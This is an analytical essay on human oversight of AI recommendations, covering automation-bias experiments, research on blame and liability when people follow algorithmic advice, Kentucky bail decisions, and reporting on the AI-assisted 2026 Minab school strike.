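Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 500 people for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They first showed participants pictures of civilians and of the destruction that drone strikes cause, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in most cases,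 and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, no better than guessing.

The participants were not soldiers, and they had no evidence of how reliable the robot was. More importantly, they could not look at the image again. The experiment is therefore good evidence about approvers whose only further information is the recommendation, and unfortunately many real approvers are in that position. It is much weaker evidence about approvers who can open a file to check the recommendation.

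Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could revise their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If officials follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make some of them worse reviewers. The study cannot establish this because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, but an agency that relies on a one-hour module to meet its oversight duties should still be concerned.

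More substantial training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan assessed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. Since the advice was wrong on only half the cases, the loss in those cases was presumably about twice the average difference.

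For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The advice changed their preferences without anyone having to miss a factual mistake. Approvers are least likely to report this kind of influence.

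Experiments like these count how often people follow bad advice, but rejecting good advice is also a mistake. An officer who refused all 1,000 recommendations would prevent every wrongful stop, but would also let 900 payments continue that should have ended. Oversight works only if people are more likely to refuse a recommendation when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Green's criticism, and oversight that worked

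In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, and their corrections often make the results less accurate or less fair. He also argues that requiring oversight that does not work gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can then blame the person who was supposed to be watching.

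Green would replace reliance on the individual reviewer with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public could then examine the justification before the agency could go ahead. The burden belongs with the agency, since a benefits officer cannot run a study of her own error rate. But the process is slow, and the agency would still need someone to notice faults that appear after adoption, when a data source changes or claimants begin to behave differently.

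In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers changed their behaviour in response to the tool, but were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had the content of the call and access to other records, so they could form a view that did not depend on the score.

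That is probably the most important difference between Allegheny and Holbrook's experiments. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing its recommendation. Simple explanations of the advice helped less. Holbrook's participants also answered first, but it didn't protect them. The difference explains why, since answering first is of limited use if you have nothing to check your answer against when a confident recommendation contradicts it.

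An office can also test how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Airport security uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, so that managers know how many the screeners miss. A benefits office could mix in closed cases in which it knows the recommendation was wrong. Officers would get feedback, which most approvers never receive, and the office could no longer claim not to know how well its review worked. Such tests could be used to punish officers for a pace they did not choose, so the results should go first to whoever sets the pace.

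### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

Suppose the invented benefits office runs such a test, with figures that are also invented. As before, the system recommends stopping 1,000 payments a month and is wrong about 100 of them. If the benefits officer spends 20 seconds on each case, about as long as Israeli officers reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza, she catches 30 of the errors. If she spends ten minutes, she can open the file and make a phone call, and she catches 80.

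| Time per case | Hours a month | Errors caught | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 30 | 70 |
| Ten minutes | 167 | 80 | 20 |
| Ten minutes for 200 marked cases, 20 seconds for the rest | 38 | 60 | 40 |

The slower review needs about 161 more hours, roughly another full-time post, and prevents 50 more wrongful stops, which is a little over three hours for each stop prevented. That seems worthwhile if a wrongful stop leaves someone without rent money for a month, although a minister with a fixed budget might have to take the hours from somewhere else. The figures also leave out the correct recommendations that the officer would sometimes refuse, which a fair comparison would count.

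The third row depends on the contractor. Suppose its engineers know that old records cause most of the errors, and mark the 200 cases with the oldest data. If those cases contain 60 of the 100 errors, the officer catches 48 of the 60 by spending ten minutes on each marked case. She catches 12 of the remaining 40 at her usual 20 seconds a case. She prevents 60 wrongful stops in total, twice as many as when she spends 20 seconds on every case, and takes less than a quarter of the time a full review would. Her skill is the same in every row, but the information and time other people give her differ.

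If the 30 errors she catches at the faster pace are among the 80 she would catch at the slower one, the 100 errors fall into three groups according to who could have prevented them. She can catch the first 30 at either pace if she pays attention, and she would be to blame if she approved them unread. She would catch another 50 only with more time for review. She would miss the last 20 at either pace, and only better data or a good appeals process would help those claimants.

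She has some power over the 50, because no payment stops until she approves it. She could take ten minutes over each case, which would let her finish 33 in 5.6 hours and leave the other 967 claimants with their money, including most of those the system was wrong about. If her managers would accept this, or would act on a complaint that 20 seconds is too short, she has much more control than the table suggests, and she bears more responsibility if she keeps quiet. If they would replace her with someone faster, she can protect claimants only until they do.

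The officer's veto gives her control over any single case she chooses to examine, but very little over the number of wrongful stops, because she cannot know which cases to choose. The manager who sets her review time may never see a claimant's name, but he can reduce the monthly total from 70 to 20. Once he has the test results, he also meets the tracing condition better than she does, since he knows how the arrangement fails and that he could change it. If he has never asked for a test, his ignorance is hardly an excuse, because he could have ordered one and she could not. Someone above him may have fixed the budget, and would then share the control. But whoever allotted the 20 seconds had more control than the officer over the outcome for the 50 people whose payments stopped because nobody had ten minutes to look at their cases.

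## Who gets blamed when a person follows AI advice

The officer in the invented benefits office has less control over the monthly total of wrongful stops than the manager who sets her pace, but people will not necessarily blame her less. Two predictions about blame seem to contradict each other. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who barely controlled the system. On that view, the officer will take the blame for the contractor's errors. The cover hypothesis holds that a recommendation protects whoever follows it, because that person can point to the advice when something goes wrong. The officer would then be safest approving every recommendation.

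### Pilots, reactors and the moral crumple zone

Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

Aviation has the longest history of dealing with this question. For decades, an American federal regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it, even as autopilots took over most of the flying. When Airbus introduced its first computer-controlled airliner in the 1980s, an aviation expert told a Minneapolis newspaper that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if it does and the handover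 still goes badly, the failure counts as the pilot's.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving two junior pilots to fly by hand. They had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. Later, whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings returned to a range the computer accepted and the stall warning sounded again. French investigators cited the crew's training and responses as well as the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough time to recover but objects to how much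 of the blame they received.

Her other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because of misleading instrument readings about the amount of cooling water. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident, but early news reports blamed human error.

The Air France pilots had to take over when their autopilot disconnected, and the operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic safety system, so neither group was following a machine's advice. The benefits officer's position is closer to that of the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, whose fault was to let the system carry on. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Police concluded that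 the driver had been streaming a television programme, so she did bear some blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines were about the machine. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the public heard of it only after investigators had traced it to the manufacturer. Wrongly stopped benefits also come to light slowly, and the officer cannot see the errors either, so she may be less likely than a pilot to be blamed. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed. Experiments can at least compare people in the same position who received different advice.

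### Punishing people who took bad advice

In one such experiment, which used real money, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*) had 60 people choose how to divide points with a charity. Each 100 points were worth £4. The selfish option gave the chooser 100 points and the charity none, while the generous option gave the chooser 60 and the charity 40. Some choosers first read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, that urged one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated the choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the chooser. The researchers picked a tenth of the evaluators at random and carried out one punishment decision from each.

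Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish chooser who had received no advice, 4.34 points punishing one who had been advised to be selfish, and 6.12 points punishing one who had been advised to be generous. Following advice to be selfish therefore reduced the punishment by about 20%, and ignoring advice to be generous increased it by about 13%.

Leib and colleagues expected people who could share responsibility with a human adviser to receive less punishment, but whether the adviser was human made no measurable difference. After selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.35 points on punishment if a person had written the advice and 4.33 if GPT-4 had. The same evaluators did assign slightly more responsibility to human advisers. On a scale from 0 (all the chooser's) to 100 (all the adviser's), human advisers got an average score of 38 and AI advisers 36 when a chooser followed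 selfish advice.

The researchers offer several explanations. Evaluators had to pay to punish but could state an opinion for free. The responsibility scale also made them think about both parties, whereas they could punish only the chooser. The most likely explanation may be that a difference of two points in 100 is too small to affect what people will pay. The researchers had not planned the responsibility analysis, so the difference still needs to be confirmed.

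The experiment is consistent with both predictions because they involve different comparisons. The cover hypothesis compares a person who follows advice with the same person acting without it or against it, and those who followed advice were held less responsible. Elish compares the person with everyone else who shaped the outcome, and the choosers still bore nearly two-thirds of the responsibility when they did what the adviser urged. They probably deserved that share, because they knew exactly what the selfish option would do and kept the money. The benefits officer, by contrast, gains nothing from a wrongful stop and does not know which recommendations are wrong. Following advice should reduce responsibility for an honest mistake by more than a fifth, but the experiment did not test honest mistakes.

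The evaluators also treated AI advice as more than a tool's output, assigning it over a third of the responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports a similar willingness to blame software in two experiments on hypothetical bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task, and they expected both advisers and decision-makers to justify themselves. But they assigned humans more forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what someone should do from now on.

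### The doctor who disagrees with the system

Legal scholars have warned that doctors who follow unusual AI advice risk malpractice liability, because the law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision.

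In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report a repeat of the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments. Higher numbers mean that participants rated the decision as more reasonable.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | 2020 | 2023 |
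|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, a doctor scored 1.22 points better when the AI agreed with her dose than when it disagreed, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose improved her score by 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI protected her more than following standard practice. In 2023 the two advantages were 0.42 and 0.29 points. Agreement with the AI still helped more than giving the standard dose, but its advantage was about a third of what it had been in 2020. The researchers recruited participants through different survey companies in the two years, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes to AI.

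Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall than the American laypeople. They found it about equally reasonable to accept a standard recommendation and an unusual one, and gave their lowest rating to the doctor who overruled a standard recommendation.

Every doctor in these stories had an AI system, so the ratings don't show whether doctors were rewarded for agreeing with it or penalized for disagreeing. Michael Bernstein and colleagues included a comparison without AI in a 2025 experiment with more than 1,300 people, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of the mock jurors sided with the patient when the story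 did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Contradicting a correct AI therefore hurt the radiologist's case roughly three times as much as sharing its mistake helped.

Some of that penalty is fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert had a warning that a colleague without AI lacked. It would be less fair if jurors treated every disagreement with AI as careless, and Bernstein suspects that people often think of AI as "magic". When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

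The way the radiologist worked also affected mock jurors' judgments. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 people read a version where the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist still saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of the mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, after the alert, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Jurors had a reason to distinguish the two, because forming a first opinion without the AI is evidence of care. But a hospital could adopt double reading mainly as a legal defence, and the experiment did not test whether it finds more bleeding.

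Doctors' fear of being wrong alone affects even patients who never sue. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because contradicting it will be held against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then go through extra scans and anxiety. Doctors don't feel safe agreeing with AI either. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a psychiatrist says "It's still the psychiatrist's fault" if a colleague trusts a machine's assessment of a patient who then dies by suicide.

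If the benefits officer expects more blame for wrongly defying a recommendation than for wrongly following one, she could approve some stops that she believes are probably wrong. Suppose she thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. She expects blame *F* if she follows it and it is wrong, and blame *D* if she defies it and it is right. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will refuse the recommendation when *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means when *p* is greater than *D* ÷ (*D* + *F*). If *D* and *F* are equal, she refuses whatever is more likely wrong than right. If *D* is 75 and *F* is 50, roughly the percentages of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist for defying the AI and for agreeing with it, she refuses only when she is more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong.

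This would look like automation bias to an observer, but it would have a different cause. Training might help an officer who trusts the system too much, but an officer who already doubts it needs a manager who won't punish her for reasonably refusing to follow its advice.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

Mock jurors and survey participants risk little, but an elected judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may lose her job. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. Court officers interviewed each defendant and used a points checklist to score the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. They could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

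In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law did not change the scoring, so it gave judges who already used the scores no new information about a defendant. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so their cases were a natural comparison group.

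After the law took effect, release without money bail became about 50% more common in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, relative to the change in high-risk cases. The scores could account for some of this increase, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the scores in about 80% of cases before the law. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges could have learned almost nothing new about them from a score.

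Albright explains the change with a model of the judge's reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and money bail would keep him in jail half the time. If the judge loses three units of reputation when a release goes wrong and one when a defendant is detained, her expected loss is 0.6 from leniency and 0.5 from money bail, so she sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces the loss from a bad release to two units, because she can say that she followed the state's advice, her expected loss from leniency falls to 0.4 and she lets him go, even though her view of him is the same.

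Albright's study is the best evidence that a recommendation changes decisions apart from the information behind it, but it is weaker evidence that a recommendation protects judges from blame. Albright observed what judges decided, not how anyone blamed them. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or concluded that their colleagues would now be more lenient. An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* referred to "reputational cover", while the current one says more cautiously that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

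Elections offer another test, since judges have most reason to avoid blame when voters are watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive vote. Afterwards their decisions returned to normal, and rates of misconduct by defendants changed little. Judges might have followed the recommendations to protect themselves from blame, but they would have done the same if they wanted to seem tough on crime. Only recommendations to release could separate the two motives.

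A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the advice. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the first bail decision, because a defendant who would have paid his bail goes home whether or not the judge requires bail.

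The Kentucky case also shows how much power lies with whoever turns a prediction into a recommendation. Under the law, about 90% of defendants fell into the groups recommended for release without money bail, while judges had been granting such release to only 32%. Legislators could have used the same scores to set a much stricter rule. If a released defendant commits a crime, they have some responsibility for the release because they chose the threshold, even though a judge made the decision.

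### Cover for the person who sets the goal

People may also try to avoid blame when they give a system its instructions. Leib and colleagues describe experiments by Nils Köbis and others in which participants could lie for money. They were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI system than when they did it themselves. Dishonesty was also more common among participants who gave the system a goal or chose its training data than among those who had to write explicit rules. Someone who asked only for high profits can tell herself that she never requested a lie, which is harder to do after writing a rule that tells the machine to lie.

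These participants were in the position of the benefits office, not of its officer. A manager there might ask a contractor to maximise savings and leave the method open, though he would probably not write "stop payments to people who are still entitled to them". He could then blame the contractor, who built the system, or the officer, who approved each stop. The experiments concern deliberate dishonesty for small sums, so they do not show that public managers behave this way, but they do suggest that investigators should read the managers' instructions as well as the officers' approvals.

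### Whether blame shows who deserves it

Philosophers disagree about whether people become responsible through a sound social practice of blame, or whether that practice must reflect a fact about them that was already true. Public blame is stronger evidence of who is responsible on the first view. Even then, the practice must be sound, so one survey cannot settle who deserves blame.

One test of the evidence is whether blame changes when a person's knowledge or control does. It partly did in Leib and colleagues' experiment, where evaluators were harsher on people who had ignored an appeal to be generous, and those people had at least been reminded what a decent choice would be. The mock jurors who blamed a radiologist more for dismissing an alert also had a sensible reason. But jurors who heard the AI's error rate were more lenient, although the radiologist's conduct was the same. The figure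 may have helped them see how hard the bleeding was to find. If so, their judgement improved, and the less informed jurors were a poor guide to what she deserved.

Hindsight distorts blame in the same direction. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. An AI alert may make this even harder, since jurors learn that the system detected the abnormality at the time. Participants in Tobia's and Bernstein's studies also knew from the start that a patient had come to harm. They did not judge the far more common cases in which a doctor disagrees with a system and nothing goes wrong.

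These reactions matter in practice even when they are unfair, because American juries decide malpractice cases and lawyers settle others by guessing what a jury would do. A hospital's lawyers have good reason to study these reactions. A philosopher or an ethics board has less reason to defer to them, especially since the jurors judged only the doctor. Leib's evaluators could divide responsibility between the chooser and the adviser, but could not assign any to the company behind GPT-4.

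We therefore learn more from these experiments about whether AI advice gives a person cover from blame than about the moral crumple zone. To test Elish's idea on the benefits office, researchers would have to tell participants that the officer had 20 seconds per case, that her manager had set this limit, and that the contractor knew which records caused errors in its system. They would also have to let participants blame all three. If most participants still chose the officer, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone, but it would do little to show that she deserved the blame.

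## Who answered for the Minab school strike and the Gaza target lists

American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Researchers tell mock jurors what happened before asking whom they blame, but the public had to learn about this strike from leaks, satellite images and statements by people who might be at fault. Information about Lavender and the Gospel, two systems the Israeli military has used to help choose targets in Gaza, has come from similar sources. American and Israeli officials have said that software assisted and humans decided, but they have not said who those people were.

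The Minab strike came on the first day of the war. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to come and collect their children. Some pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor's final figure is 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and estimates 157 to 168 deaths in total. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, from Iranian state media. The lower counts are probably more accurate, since Airwars checked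 its list name by name.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also gained three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. It even appeared in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still coded the building as a military target, and officers at US Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

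The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account of a discovery that never reached the people developing targets.

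Central Command also had reason to know that much of its data was old. Three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to reverify outdated intelligence. Senior officials bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the CNN report for China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds that analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats because Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets. When the war began, they had not reached many of the lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab.

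Updating the mobile threats first was sensible, because a building will still be there the next day. That is also a reason to postpone a strike on the building until someone has checked it. Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper has said that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which may explain why commanders did not want to wait, but not why nobody compared a recent image with an old one. That comparison would have been a much smaller task than updating the whole database.

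The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90% under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in September and summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but a more restrained summary, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), also cites Bloomberg as reporting that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site.

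Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at one of the affected offices, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Staff knew before the cuts that the lists were out of date, and the cuts removed people who were trying to fix them.

American doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder notes that it remains unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting.

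The evidence that the data was old is stronger than the evidence that commanders bypassed warnings. Several news organisations, using different sources, agree that the data was old, and anyone can compare the satellite images. The claim about the warnings comes from CNN's three anonymous sources. It is also the most serious claim for the commanders, because it means they knew their information might be wrong.

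### What Maven and Claude did

At the time of the strike, Palantir's Maven platform included Anthropic's language model Claude. Published accounts differ on what each of them contributed.

| Account | Maven | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers | Works with Maven but "does not directly create targets" |
| Albergotti | Can suggest targets and rank ways to hit them | Scans and summarises documents |
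| The Decoder | Platform in which Claude ran | Suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day |
| EconoTimes, on Bloomberg's report | Included the school site among those recommended for attack | Not mentioned |

Some of the disagreement may be about what it means to recommend a target. Albergotti's sources think the base was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. If so, Maven did not discover the site, but it could still have included it in the recommendations for the first day. That would fit every account except The Decoder's, which attributes the suggestions to Claude and relies on earlier reports.

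Choosing targets from an old list is still an important contribution to a strike. When the list has thousands of entries and there is too little time to check them all, its order affects which buildings the military attacks without rechecking them. Nobody has published the ranking Maven gave the Minab site, or what the screen showed about the age of the data.

Palantir's descriptions of AI's role vary with the subject. In March its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called the Iran campaign the first large combat operation "really driven" by technology and AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). In October, *Palantir CTO says the Pentagon has already replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reported his reply to the idea that AI picks the targets: "That's not what's happening." He described targeting as a process instead. The two statements are compatible,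 since software can speed up an operation without choosing what to hit. But if Palantir takes credit for the speed, it is fair to ask how that speed affected the checks.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent four hours of work on each strike, compared with about 14 seconds now. Planning a strike is not the same as verifying its target, and much of the old work was presumably calculation that nobody needs to do by hand. Even so, cutting the time from four hours to 14 seconds removes almost all of a planner's chances to notice a painted playground.

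Language models may have increased the pace further. Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included such models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). She says the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding as a result.

Anthropic's restrictions on Claude did not address this problem. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon later labelled it a supply-chain risk and stopped using its products. The ban on fully autonomous weapons, like the claim that AI is only a tool, depends on whether a human makes the decision. It would therefore not cover a system that recommends targets for a human to approve.

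Sankar says the Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other companies' models, with no operational impact. If he is right, Claude was interchangeable, and the people who designed the process around it influenced the result more than the model's maker did. An investigator trying to reproduce the recommendation would also have to recover the model and data of 28 February, because the current system would not show what the old one did.

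### Human error and overreliance on AI

In March, many critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti, of the news site Semafor, that the blame lay with the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Officials similarly told The New York Times that the strike was a common kind of wartime error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

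History gives them some support, because outdated information and false assumptions can lead to civilian deaths without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof similarly compares Minab to an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and the Kabul drone strike of 2021.

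Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. That is a good reason to use AI to check targets, but weak evidence that AI played no part in the strike, because nobody is known to have run such a check. Staff who believe a system is good at spotting such mistakes may also look less carefully themselves.

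Bloomberg reported in September that, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, some Central Command personnel had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Erfan adds in his summary that some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Overreliance is human behavior, though according to his headline the Pentagon blames AI. Bloomberg's sources also listed flawed intelligence and old imagery among the causes, and EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg did not describe the software as ordering the attack.

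"Humans were at fault" and "people relied too much on AI" can therefore both be true. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Semafor's and spoke six months later, so their account of its findings deserves more weight. But they are unnamed, and the Pentagon has not released the document they described.

Bloomberg's report and CNN's are harder to reconcile. CNN reported that senior officials went ahead despite warnings that the data was old. Bloomberg reported that some staff relied on Maven to warn them and it never did. Perhaps the warnings reached senior commanders but did not appear on the screens of the people preparing the strikes. In that case the commanders had no excuse, and the staff had a partial one, because they reasonably took the lack of a warning to mean that the data was current. If the same people saw the general warning and still expected Maven to find the bad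 entries, they had reason to doubt the list and no good reason to think the software would resolve that doubt.

The commanders could have kept every unverified target near homes or public buildings off the first day's list, though this would have had some military drawbacks. They did not need to know which entry was wrong, so a general warning about old data was enough, even if it did not identify this building as a school.

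In Erfan's summary, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir is right about the data, because the DIA maintained it. Whether Palantir was responsible for identifying deficiencies depends on what it promised. If the contract and training made clear that Maven did not check the age of its sources, the military was at fault for letting staff believe that it did. If Palantir encouraged that belief, its disclaimer is much weaker.

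After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, partly to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan sees this as repairing the gap that contributed to the deaths. Adding the feature was not an admission of fault, and American courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But the feature does suggest that the check was technically possible. The military could have asked for it before the war, and was as well placed to do so as Palantir was to offer it.

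Calling the AI a tool explains little of what happened at Minab. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and no published account contradicts him. But the approver may have seen only a target that the DIA had coded as military, that Maven had recommended and that nobody from the civilian-harm team had questioned. To find out who could have prevented the strike on the school, an inquiry would also have to examine the people who left the 2019 note in an unconnected tool, cut the staff and set the pace.

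### An inquiry without a report

The Pentagon began such an inquiry. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. That was the right scope because it left open whether the last person in the chain was responsible.

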